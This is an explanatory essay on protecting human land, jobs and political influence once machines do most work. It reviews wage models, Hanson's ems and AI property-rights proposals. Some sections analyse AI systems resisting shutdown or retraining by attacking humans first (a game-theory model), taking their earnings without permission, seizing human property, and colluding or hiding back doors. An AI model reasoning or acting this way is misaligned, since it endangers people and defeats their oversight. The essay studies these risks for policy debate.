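# Protected human spaces and human influence in an economy run mostly by machines

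## What people stand to lose when machines do most of the work

A protected human space is something a society sets aside for people in an economy where artificial intelligence (AI) systems and robots produce most goods and services. It can be a stretch of land, a planet, a list of jobs, the right to vote and hold office, or a market that machines may enter only on certain terms. Such spaces are meant to protect people's power as well as their income. People have influence over companies and governments partly because both depend on them. If machines took over most production, that influence could weaken even if nobody seized power and nobody went hungry.

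If machine activity grows to a thousand times human activity, setting something aside for people might keep them influential, or it might only keep them safe in a small part of the world. Here, the machine economy means all the production, trade and investment that AI systems and robots carry out, whoever owns them. The human economy is the part in which people do the work or make the decisions. A reserved territory is an area of land or space where the rules bar or limit machine activity for people's benefit. A reserved domain is a kind of work, decision, office or right that only people may hold, wherever they exercise it.

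### Why economic weight has carried political weight

Governments have long needed ordinary people for their labour, their taxes and their service in armies and police forces. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that this need pushed states towards more inclusive and responsive institutions. A state that competes through industry needs educated workers, so it pays for schools. One that recruits its army from the general population has a reason to give that population political rights. Even dictatorships need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government.

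States that live on oil give a rough idea of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. Political scientists call them rentier states because their income comes mainly from resource rents rather than taxes on citizens. Kulveit and colleagues note that people who pay no taxes tend to take less part in politics. A government with oil money can also buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Norway is one exception. It had a parliament and a broad franchise long before it found oil in 1969, and it is still a democracy. But Norway still needs its workers and taxpayers, so its example doesn't show what would happen in a state that needed neither.

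Kulveit and colleagues, who research AI and its governance, use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a loss of human influence that happens as machines replace people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. Their argument begins with the observation that economies, states and cultures mostly deliver what people want, though nothing in their nature guarantees it. People keep them that way deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do so without intending to, because these systems run on human labour and thought and break down when they fail the people who supply it. A customer can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want their wages, and the customer has money for the coffee mainly from doing something that others will pay for.

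Third, both routes weaken as the systems rely less on people. A strike doesn't threaten an employer who can switch to AI labour, and an employer in a harmful industry no longer has to find people willing to do the work. Fourth, markets and governments already reward some things that are bad for people, and capable AI systems would pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff do. Fifth, trouble in one system spreads to the rest, since companies can use money to get favourable policy and then use that policy to make more money. Repairs can also backfire. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people who have lost their influence over the economy come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. The conclusion is that, with enough drift in the same direction, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and in the worst case they cannot feed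 themselves.

In this account, people can lose influence without anyone seeking power. A firm that insists on human review of every decision loses business to one that does not, and a ministry with human clerks looks slow beside one without them. People can also lose influence without becoming poor. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off while their part in economic decisions shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice because the usual measures of prosperity would be rising.

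The crucial step in the argument is an extrapolation from history, because no state has yet been able to run without its people. Retired people in rich democracies are an obvious counterexample. They do little paid work and no military service, but they vote in large numbers and get their way fairly often. However, they live under institutions that grew up around working populations, and they have allies among workers, who expect to retire one day. A population in which nobody was needed would have no such allies.

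Kulveit and colleagues list several possible remedies, including rules requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI systems owning assets or taking part in markets, and taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human participation in key sectors. Protected human spaces are a measure of the same kind. Kulveit and colleagues expect such measures to serve "mostly as stopgaps", because each gives up some output, and the more it gives up, the more a company gains by getting round it. A country that accepts the loss also falls behind countries that do not, so the strongest economies could be the ones whose people have the least influence. This reasoning applies most strongly to a rule that gives up a lot of output and that one country adopts alone. A rule that gives up little, or that all the strong states enforce together, would face less pressure, and even a stopgap can allow time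 to develop something more durable.

### What happens to wages

The economic half of the argument depends on the claim that human work will become a negligible part of what the economy produces. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) works out the conditions for this. He assumes that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the know-how to turn computing power into any kind of work that people do, at some finite cost. He also assumes that the stock of computing power keeps growing without limit.

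Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work that the economy must have more of if it is to keep growing, such as producing energy, moving goods or doing science. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality or live performance, is valuable, but growth can go on without more of it. Suppose people alone did some of the bottleneck work while machines did the rest. Machine output would swell, the human part would stay fixed, and it would pay to move computing power into the human part until the imbalance disappeared. So machines end up doing all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. In the simplest case, where all work is of this kind, total output becomes

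output = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to replicate everything workers do, and *A* is what one unit of computing power adds to output. People and machines used to multiply each other's efforts, as a factory and its workforce do. Now their contributions merely add up.

If a bookkeeper's job takes computing power worth $40,000 a year, no employer will pay a bookkeeper more than $40,000. Competition between employers keeps the wage from falling much below that, because hiring the bookkeeper frees the computing power for other uses. People doing supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, because at any higher wage a machine would be doing the work. Pay therefore stays above zero, but it settles at or below the price of the computing power that would do the same job and does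 not keep up with the economy.

The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, is then at most *H* divided by *Q* + *H*. *H* hardly changes while *Q* grows, so the share tends to zero. At the high end of the estimates Restrepo uses, a human brain performs 10^18 operations a second, so eight billion people perform about 10^28. He puts all the world's computers together far lower, at about 10^21, and gives one estimate of 10^54 for the long-run ceiling. Once computing power reached about 10^31, machines would have a thousand times the computing power of human brains, and the labour share could be at most 0.1 per cent.

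Current statistics are little help in predicting whether this will happen. Kulveit and colleagues describe the American labour share as stable at around 60% for over a century, but *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), using figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports a fall from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019. The same paper proves that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, more automation can lower the labour share while raising average wages. Even a long period of rising wages would therefore not show that workers were keeping their share of income.

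The result also depends on machines being able to do every essential task. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, model what happens if machines can't do some of them. Workers move into those tasks, the scarcity of workers pushes up their pay, and the human share of income settles at a substantial level. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, from the research organisation Forethought, considers other ways for the share to stay above zero. It finds that most people would still be about as dispensable as with a share of zero if the share levelled off at under 5%, or if a handful of star entertainers earned nearly all of it.

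A small share of an enormous economy can still be a good income, though whether it would be is in dispute. Restrepo makes an argument about this that bears directly on protected spaces. He argues that workers as a group cannot lose from AGI, because some of them could always move to a no-AGI zone and produce as before. If a representative 1% of the workforce moved there, they would produce 1% of the old total wage bill, and the AGI economy would lose whatever they had been adding to it. Competitive markets have already arranged production so that no such move can raise total output, so the loss must be at least as large as the gain. Workers must therefore already earn at least as much in the AGI economy as they did before it.

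The proof works only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges that if production also needs land or energy in limited supply, a no-AGI zone has to compete with the AGI economy for them, and the proof no longer holds. He thinks the damage would be limited, because AGI would help expand their supply and because wages and rents combined would still rise. But a higher total would not necessarily help people who own no land, because they would get none of the rent.

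In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) bases the pessimistic case on this scarcity. Subsistence is the income that just keeps a person alive. Barnett starts from a standard formula in which output depends on labour, capital and land, each raised to a power, with the powers adding up to one. The wage is the output that one more worker adds. If AI systems can stand in for workers, building more of them is like adding to the labour force, and if the supply of land is fixed, each additional worker adds less. The wage falls further when land has a larger power in the formula. In an invented example with powers of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, multiplying labour and capital by a thousand halves the wage. With powers of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the same increase cuts the wage to about an eighth of its original level.

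Better technology can make up such losses, and a doubling of productivity would cancel the first of them. Barnett grants that this could keep wages rising for many years after AGI arrives. He doubts that it can last, because productivity growth of just 1% a year would, over 30,000 years, multiply output per worker by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, crowding pushes wages down. In an economy of human workers, wages cannot stay below subsistence, because people die and labour becomes scarce again. AI workers need only energy, so wages could fall far below what a person needs to eat. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages crash below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance that they do so within 100. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

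In *What About The Horses?*, the economics writer Tabarrok (2025) replies that people and AI systems are not perfect substitutes. They would be only if one AI system could replace the same number of people in every task, such as ten programmers and also ten piano teachers. Even workers with and without degrees are far from perfect substitutes for each other. If the ratios differ between tasks, people and AI systems can each specialise, and more AI labour raises the amount a person can produce. Horses were replaced because engines outperformed them by about the same margin in every task and because horses could not use the new machines. Tabarrok also expects the human owners of AI systems to spend much of their new income on things that people make. He admits that wages could still fall if the goods people produce became so plentiful that their prices dropped faster than output rose.

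Barnett replies to the point about specialising that trade can benefit both sides and still leave one of them without enough to eat. Restrepo's model helps to narrow the disagreement. In it, the ratio between human and machine ability can differ from task to task, as Tabarrok insists it does, and people specialise in whatever work saves the most computing power. Specialising raises their wages but doesn't remove the cap on them. The cap depends on *A*, the value of a unit of computing power, which would fall if land or energy ran short. Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion in a review of the economics of full automation. They find that the labour share falls sharply in nearly every model, while wages may rise or fall depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change. A collapse in the labour share is thus much better supported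 than a collapse in wages, and it is the share that bears on political influence.

### Counting what people do and counting what they own

Two calculations of how fast the human share could shrink give very different results, because one counts what people produce and the other counts what they own.

The figures below show economic activity if a machine economy starts at 1% of human output and doubles every year while the human economy grows 3% a year. Human output in the starting year is 100.

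| Year | Machine output | Human output | Human share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 99% |
| 5 | 32 | 116 | 78% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 134 | 12% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 156 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 181 | 0.02% |

Very little seems to happen for the first five years. The machine economy overtakes the human one after about seven years and is a thousand times larger after a little more than seventeen. Nothing ever goes wrong in the human economy, and people produce 80% more at the end than at the start.

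The example assumes that the doubling never stops, that machines can build more machines without waiting for people, and that people's own work gains almost nothing from the machine economy's growth. The first assumption is the most doubtful. Twenty doublings would make the machine economy about a million times larger, and energy, minerals, war or politics could interrupt that growth. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual disempowerment accounts in general for taking uninterrupted technological progress for granted. But an interruption would have to come early to preserve the human share. If the machine economy stopped growing altogether after year ten, people's share would already have fallen to an eighth of the total.

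The ownership share is the fraction of all capital, machines included, that belongs to people. If human-owned capital grew 28% a year and all other capital grew 30%, the ratio of human-owned to other capital would fall about 1.5% a year. After 50 years, the ratio would be 46% of its starting value. If people began with 90% of all capital, they would still have 81%.

The ratio falls much more slowly in the ownership example because people own the machines and share in their growth. The two growth rates differ by two percentage points, perhaps because people spend some of their returns instead of reinvesting them, or invest slightly less well. At that pace the ratio takes about 45 years to halve, while in the activity example it halves nearly every year. Both examples could describe the same world, in which people do 0.02% of the work and own four-fifths of the capital.

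Ownership is therefore the better thing to protect where wealth is concerned. At 28% annual growth, a $1,000 holding becomes about $230 million in 50 years. *Life after work*, published by Mechanize, a company that wants work fully automated, relies on growth of this kind when it predicts that even small holdings will be enough for a comfortable retirement. It concedes that people who own nothing beforehand could miss out, though it rates the risk as small for citizens of rich democracies.

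Ownership has more weaknesses as a guarantee of influence. The result is very sensitive to the gap in growth rates. If people spent more and their capital grew 20% a year against 30%, the ratio would fall by 98% in 50 years. Capital can also be human-owned while most humans own little of it. Growiec and colleagues quote Gini coefficients for the United States, which run from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything. The figures are 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) shows that on paths where full automation drives labour income to zero, saving out of wages disappears too, so people who start with nothing could not easily catch up by saving.

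Owning something also doesn't mean directing it. An owner who leaves every decision to AI managers, because markets move too fast for a person to follow, has an income but little control. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution with most of the advantages but lost power to entrepreneurs. The calculation also assumes that human property stays secure for 50 years among much stronger neighbours.

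### Two economies on one planet

It may seem that people could avoid the contest by leaving the machines to themselves. AI systems may find it quicker and cheaper to trade with each other than with people. If enough of their trade took place this way, they could form an economy that was nominally connected to the human one but did not need it. Growiec and colleagues describe a case where AI systems control the proceeds of their own work, with or without permission, and use them to buy capital. As long as the AI systems respect human property, both economies accumulate capital side by side. Machine-owned capital grows faster, so its share of the total approaches 100%, while the human economy continues at its old pace and becomes a smaller part of the whole. Inequality among people might even decline, because the new fortunes would no longer go to people.

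This might be tolerable if the human and machine economies were separate, but they would still share a planet. Growiec and colleagues expect that they could come into conflict over energy, land and minerals, unless the machine economy operated entirely in space. The conflict need not be violent. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sketches a scenario in which farmland in region after region earns more when it is covered with solar panels that power machines. Food runs short, pollution that doesn't harm machines builds up, and people protest but lack the economic or political power to make anyone listen. The scenario is not a forecast, but each sale of land in it could be lawful and voluntary.

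How much such competition would hurt people depends on what they own. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy where machine-made goods become almost free while land, good locations and energy connections stay scarce. Rents rise if buyers end up spending less in total on automated goods, because they use the money they save to bid for what remains scarce. Each group's access to those scarce things is a weighted average of its share of purchasing power and its share of the assets. As an illustration, suppose the two weights are equal and people have 0.02% of the purchasing power. They would get about 0.01% of the access if they owned none of the land, and about a quarter if they owned half of it.

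A reserve of land can protect people's access to land even when they have almost no income to bid with. But wherever machine activity raises the price of land, the reserve will become more tempting to take or to buy up piece by piece. Air, water and climate effects also cross its boundary in both directions. A reserve therefore depends on decisions made outside it, so it matters what kind of influence the people inside would have over those decisions.

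### Surviving, being rich and having a say

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an outcome in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going. It counts the loss as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain that influence. The description is coherent because people can survive and be wealthy without having influence. Survival means that people go on living in numbers and conditions that allow them to continue as a species. Wealth means that they can buy or use what they want. A population that is well looked after and receives generous allowances has both, but may have no power over anything, including how large those allowances are.

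The boundary of a protected space separates two kinds of human influence. Control inside is people's power to decide what happens within the space, including who may live there, what they build and how they settle disputes. Say outside is their power to affect the rules and direction of the wider, machine-run economy. A valley with an elected council and a ban on robots would have a great deal of control inside. But if its residents had no part in deciding how much heat, smoke or traffic the surrounding machine economy produced, they would have no say outside, and their control inside might eventually do them little good. People with no territory of their own could have a great deal of say outside if they held the deciding votes in a government whose laws bind every machine.

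Any proposal to reserve something for people, and any historical precedent for one, can be examined by asking what it reserves and who bears the loss. Land, an office and a list of jobs protect different things. Land can feed people whom nobody employs, while reserved jobs give people wages and perhaps a place where decisions are made. The loss is the output that machines would have produced, and it may fall on a landowner, a taxpayer, a customer who pays more for human work, or the machine economy as a whole. Whoever bears it has a reason to want the arrangement ended.

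The third question is who enforces the boundary. A boundary against a much stronger neighbour needs a guarantor that is both able and willing to defend it. The residents may be too weak, and a state that no longer needs them may be able but unwilling. The fourth question is whether people have influence beyond the boundary. An arrangement may do well on the first three questions and still leave people in control only of what is inside, dependent for everything else on the goodwill of whoever runs the other 99.98% of the economy.

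## Machine cities, human land and one law of property

Two books from the 2010s describe a future in which machines do nearly all the work and people keep a large part of the Earth's surface. In both, people keep their land because they own it under property law, and the machines leave it alone even though they could take it.

### Dense cities for the machines

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) imagines that the first machines to replace human workers cheaply are brain emulations, or ems. Engineers scan a person's brain and run a model with the same connections on a fast computer. The em thinks as that person did, and running another copy takes only spare hardware.

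A typical em runs at about a thousand times human speed. Two ems can talk without awkward delays only if their hardware is within about 15 kilometres, and an hour's drive across town would feel to them like six weeks. So most ems live in a few tall, hot cities, where cooling pipes take up about half the volume. They have little use for the countryside. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson says this leaves the rest of the Earth to humans "at least for a while".

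Humans in this world live on what they own. Ems are so like human workers that if they do one job better than humans, they probably do nearly all jobs better, so every human has to retire. Copies of ems compete with each other until an em's wage barely covers the cost of running it. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2011) after a conversation with Hanson, summed up the result as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots." Julian Simon argued that growing populations make people richer, and Thomas Malthus that they push wages down to subsistence. Caplan expects biological humans to live well because they will own land, capital and vast numbers of robots. One of his readers replied that this works only for those who own enough land to live on, since everyone else would face enormous rents. Hanson himself says in the MIT IDE interview that humans are rich "collectively". He advises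 everyone to get assets or insurance well in advance, because the change could be over within five years of starting.

The em economy doubles every few weeks. Hanson bases this on how long a factory takes to duplicate its own mass, and on how growth sped up when farming replaced foraging and again when industry replaced farming. With a doubling every three weeks, output would grow about 165,000-fold in a year. Human wealth also rises fast, but the human share of the total falls, and at this pace even a small difference in returns shrinks that share quickly. If human wealth doubled every four weeks and em wealth every three, the ratio of human to em wealth would fall by 95% in the first year.

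Hanson estimates that the em era will last a year or two in human time, and he doesn't try to predict what follows. A typical em would live through one or two thousand years in that period. He thinks the humans outside the cities might be treated like today's retirees, "who we rarely kill or steal from". Young ems would have their own reason to keep up that custom, because they can expect to retire too. An em's mind grows inflexible with experience, so after a subjective century or more of work it has to retire to a slower and cheaper speed. But Hanson also warns that instability in em society limits how long slow retirees, and humans with them, can expect to last.

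Companies have trained very capable AI systems before anyone has emulated a human brain. An emulation would remember being human and would keep human habits about property. A trained system might not have those habits, in which case its incentives would have to make it respect property.

### A line on the map

The "libertarian utopia" in physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) deliberately divides the land into machine-only, mixed and human-only zones. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary for the Future of Life Institute, describes it as a world where humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligent machines live in peace because of property rights.

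With superintelligent machines competing for every contract, people could not count on wages. They would have to live on their property, by selling land to machines, collecting rent on the land they keep, and earning returns on their shares. Dividing land into zones doesn't determine how fast the machine economy grows or when the arrangement ends, but growth would make the human zones more tempting to buy. Hanson's humans are safe as long as ems have no use for the countryside, whereas Tegmark's machines may have an excellent use for human land and are kept out only by the owner's right to refuse.

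The zones therefore last as long as property law does. Tegmark presents them as one of twelve possible futures. Another, which Conn lists as "Conquerors", also has superintelligent machines, but they do not respect what people own. In that future, AI decides that humans are a threat or a waste of resources and gets rid of them.

### Why conflict can pay under present law

Both designs assume that machines can own things and make deals. At present they can't, because an AI system is the property of the company that made it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein (2026) argue that this makes a violent conflict more likely.

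Suppose a company owns an AI system whose goals only partly match the company's. The company gains by shutting the system down or retraining it, and the police and courts would support the company. A system that can plan ahead will foresee this, and it gains by acting first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game with two players, humans and AIs. Each can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. In the table, the AIs' payoff comes first and the humans' second.

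| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

The AIs get a higher payoff by attacking, whatever the humans do. They get 1,000 instead of nothing if the humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the humans don't. The same is true for the humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Threatening the AIs with punishment makes no difference, because an AI that already expects to be deleted has nothing more to lose.

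A right not to be deleted would help a little. Humans could still make AIs work for them, but would have to treat them somewhat better. This would keep the peace only if the AIs got more than 1,000 and humans kept more than 3,000. Otherwise the AIs would rather rebel, or humans would rather leave the AIs alone, which would invite an attack. Both conditions can hold if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is 3,999, even though the game would otherwise be the same. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that AIs would believe such a promise, since humans would lose whatever the AIs gained from it.

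Contracts can leave both humans and AIs better off. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. A court can enforce such a deal, though it could not enforce a promise not to destroy the courts. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, while an attack gains the attacker at most 5,000 and ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has more than it could have won by attacking. The AIs also need property rights, to keep what they earn, and the right to sue anyone who damages them. Salib and Goldstein would not give them rights to privacy, to improve themselves or to reproduce. Copying an AI is as easy as copying a file, and enough copies could upset the balance.

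Even then, peace is only one of two stable outcomes. A side that expects an attack still does better to attack, so the law has to give each side reason to believe that the other intends to trade. The model also leaves out discounting, the lower value of gains that come later or may never come. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally only raise the number of trades needed. But if the discount is steep enough, no number of trades is enough. When each trade is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%. With one trade a day, that is a discount of about 20% a year. A machine that saw a one in four chance each year that trade with humans would end would do better to attack.

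These payoffs are only illustrations, as Salib and Goldstein say, and more frequent trade would relax the condition. They cite evidence that commerce reduces violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. In those cases, however, each group still had something the other could use.

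Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if human labour loses its value, because once people had sold their resources, AIs would gain more by taking than by trading. They think people could stay useful even after AIs surpass them at everything, as long as the AIs are limited by something people don't need. For example, an AI short of chips would gain by hiring people to look after its servers and saving its chips for better uses, but this would not work for an AI short of energy, because people need energy too. If human work becomes a vanishing share of output, as Restrepo finds, the gains from trading with people would become tiny compared with the machine economy, while people's land and shares could still be well worth seizing. Salib and Goldstein's model assumes that the prize for an attack never grows.

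### Why nobody seizes Alaska

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that wants to fully automate work, tries to make an argument that does not depend on human labour. It allows for people who produce nothing and live entirely on rents and dividends.

Assadi starts with Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could take it. Seizing it would be illegal, but they have the votes to amend the constitution, and they would win a war. They don't do it partly because they feel goodwill towards Alaskans, but mainly, in his view, because everyone would realise they might be next. People who expect to lose what they have stop working and investing, so even those who took part in the seizure would find less to buy.

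His historical example is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, which nationalised industry, requisitioned crops and abolished private trade. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, he says that as a result industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and what is now St Petersburg by almost 60%. Russia was also fighting a civil war in those years, so the policy can't have caused all of this. But Lenin gave it up within a few years, which suggests he thought it had done much of the damage.

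The argument doesn't require machines to like people or share human values. Assadi notes that many hunter-gatherer bands had weak property rights and forced good hunters to share their kills, sometimes by murdering those who refused. He concludes that respect for property is a convention people adopted because it let large societies work together. An AI system with savings and trading partners would have the same reason to follow that convention, but one that owns nothing would not, so he wants AIs to have property. The scheme would be impossible under laws that bar AIs from owning property.

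On AXRP, Filan objects that machines could draw the line between those who do useful work and those who don't. Assadi replies that humans would become useless first, and the weakest AI systems would then see stronger ones coming. These weaker systems still earn wages, but they can expect to become obsolete and live on their savings, so a rule that the useless lose their property would eventually apply to them too. Filan then supposes that one kind of AI can never become obsolete and does 60% of all work. Assadi answers that the systems doing the other 40% might refuse to work for the same pay once they had seen what happened to the humans.

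Both replies depend on conditions that may not hold. The sequence works only if AI keeps improving and the older systems can't upgrade themselves. Filan points out that the strike works only if the leading systems can't cheaply replace the strikers with copies of themselves. Assadi answers that threatened systems could destroy the computers they run on, leaving nothing to take, but he agrees that it is an open question whether they could.

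AI companies would bear much of the cost, because they would pay to train an AI and then have to pay it wages. Filan wonders whether this is really a proposal to pause AI development. Assadi suggests that a company could keep a share of the AI's earnings, or train systems that hand over their wages willingly, which would give it a commercial reason to get their goals right. Filan replies that a company able to do that could make its systems do anything it wanted, so people would hardly need the protection. Assadi sees property law as a backup. The first AIs may behave well, but their successors' values could drift, and he wants the law to be protecting people before that happens.

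Assadi names three ways for the scheme to fail:

- A single superintelligence could pull so far ahead that it needed nobody else's work or trust. He puts the chance of the runaway software progress that might produce one at 5–10%, because such a burst would have to make do with the chips that already existed and with data it generated itself.
- AIs with far better coordination than humans could agree to respect property only among those able to coordinate as they do.
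- AIs could agree on a rule that protects AIs and nobody else.

He thinks these become less likely if machines enter the economy gradually, because the machines would have spent years working beside people under the same laws. On AXRP he puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5–10% if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These are guesses, but he expects the proposal to roughly halve the danger, with most of the remaining risk coming from cases that property law can't address.

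The Alaska example proves less than it seems to. Alaskans work, pay federal taxes, elect two senators and have relatives in other states. An American in Ohio can imagine losing everything as they did without imagining being a different kind of creature, but an AI system that watched people lose their land might see itself as nothing like them.

### Ants, pigs and an ice cream seller

People have never included animals in their law of property, so machines that become much stronger than people might exclude them in the same way. Assadi answers this objection with an argument from the researcher Katja Grace, who argues that the main reason people don't trade with ants is that they can't talk to them. Ants could do useful jobs, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, if they could understand an offer. People can understand offers, so machines could go on dealing with them.

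On AXRP, Filan worries that advanced machines may deal with each other in ways that humans can't follow, as an ant can't understand what a company is. Assadi compares Amazon with a man who sells ice cream on the beach. The man couldn't explain Amazon's corporate structure or its software, but Amazon doesn't take his cart. Assadi's point is that taking part in the simple kinds of trade he understands is enough to protect him. That may be true, but he also has the police, the courts and a vote, and Amazon controls none of them. The comparison assumes a state that is stronger than Amazon and willing to act for the ice cream seller. If machines ran the state as well, he would no longer have an independent state to protect him.

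Pigs are a harder case. Filan points out that a pig doesn't want to die, and that people who expect superior machines might spare pigs to set a good example. Assadi replies that animals don't follow such a rule themselves, and that until recently few people had thought about machine successors at all. Yet Filan estimates that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, though they are more often vegetarian than the general public. They have thought the most about machines treating humans as humans treat pigs, and for most of them this hasn't been reason enough to stop eating meat. Machines might take the danger more seriously, since each generation would see the next one arrive.

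A rule that excluded only humans would be easy to state and check. Assadi expects machines to have trouble agreeing on one because even perfectly rational parties can't always prove what they know or how strong they are, and can't bind their future selves. Machines might show each other their code, but neural networks are hard to read even for their makers. They might jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces an agreement, but one party could hide a back door in it. He also expects conflicts between mixed groups of people and machines to be more common than conflicts between all machines and all people. Denying AIs rights would make the second kind more likely, because it would give every AI the same grievance.

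These are good reasons to doubt that machines would act as one. But people with ordinary powers of coordination have often agreed to respect property within a group and ignore it outside. Settlers in North America and Australia took land from its inhabitants for generations, while courts protected each settler's farm from other settlers. Everybody could see who was a settler, so few settlers had to fear that their own land would be taken next.

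### The Tasmanians

Assadi treats Tasmania as the clearest case of a stronger people gaining by taking everything. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population lost many of its tools and skills. Europeans arrived around 1800. They killed many of the Tasmanians in a scattered war and removed most of the survivors to a small island, where most of them died. In reply to those who expect machines to do the same, Assadi argues that machines that developed inside the human economy would be in a different position in two ways. The gap in technology between Europeans and Tasmanians was enormous from their first meeting, and the two peoples had never shared a system of property.

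He also says that the Tasmanians had no authorities the Europeans could have negotiated with, but the record is less simple. In the early 1830s the colony's agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded many of the survivors to leave their land. In 1846 some of those exiled to Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country by agreement. Their descendants still live in Tasmania. This suggests that the two sides could talk and make promises, but the Tasmanians had nobody to enforce the promises made to them. A shared system of property helps people only if someone will enforce it on their behalf, and they might lose that enforcement even after centuries of sharing the system.

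Assadi points out on AXRP that most conquests were milder. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands under the British. The Mongols, according to their own chronicle, planned to kill the Chinese and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, suggested taxing them instead. His advice made sense only because the Chinese produced something to tax. The Spanish and the British also ruled through local elites because they needed the population to work. These cases show that conquerors often spare useful people, but they give little reason to expect the same for people whom nobody needs.

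### Taxes that name nobody

Nobody has to break property law to take most of what people own. Whoever writes the tax laws can do it.

Suppose a machine-run business would pay $5 million a year to rent a certain plot. At an interest rate of 5%, the plot is worth $100 million, and the family that owns and lives on it is rich. If the government then taxes land at 90% of its rental value, the family owes $4.5 million a year and must sell unless it has a comparable income. The buyer would owe the tax too, so the price falls to $10 million. A tax on the whole rental value would reduce the price to zero. The land costs the business $5 million a year in every case, whether the money goes to the family or to the treasury.

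Such a law doesn't mention humans or exempt machines. An AI system whose land earns more than the tax has little reason to think it will be next, so the fear that protects Alaska hardly applies. One reply is that others could use the same trick against any owner who makes poor use of an asset, including older AI systems, and that these owners would join people in opposing it. This reply is fair where machines own a lot of land, but much weaker where people own the land and machines own the factories, because a land tax then falls almost entirely on people.

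Governments have taken property from idle owners without ruining confidence in property generally. After the Second World War, Japan made absentee landlords sell their farmland, which it passed on to the tenants who farmed it. Inflation soon made the landlords' payments almost worthless. Investment didn't collapse, and the following decades brought some of the fastest growth in history. The reform was justified and widely supported, but the landlords who lost had lived on rent from land that others worked, as people would in both Hanson's world and Tegmark's.

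Assadi's argument is mainly about total expropriation, and on AXRP he concedes a good deal about partial expropriation. He expects AIs to control most property in the long run, because they will earn more and invest what they earn. He thinks wars and revolutions will continue and some people will lose their property in them. He also grants that Thomas Jefferson's policy of pressing American Indians to sell most of their land was economically rational, though he doesn't call it just. The argument about Alaska therefore gives a strong neighbour little reason not to force a sale on good terms.

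Small seizures could also lead to larger ones. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5% chance of taking some human property, and that others follow once one does. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one takes property is 63%. Assadi replies that the AIs might police each other, since all of them would suffer if the system broke down. But they would have much more reason to stop a thief than to repeal a tax.

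A law could exempt a fixed area of land for each person, or divide the revenue from a land tax equally among everyone. Either would deal with much of the problem, but people would need enough political power to pass the law and keep it in force.

### What owners could decide

Property does give its owners some influence over what others do. Shareholders vote at company meetings, and a landlord can write limits on heat or smoke into a lease. In a world divided like Tegmark's, people would keep much more influence by leasing land to machines than by selling it, because a landlord can bargain again each time the lease runs out. This would work only as long as courts enforced leases against tenants far richer than their landlords.

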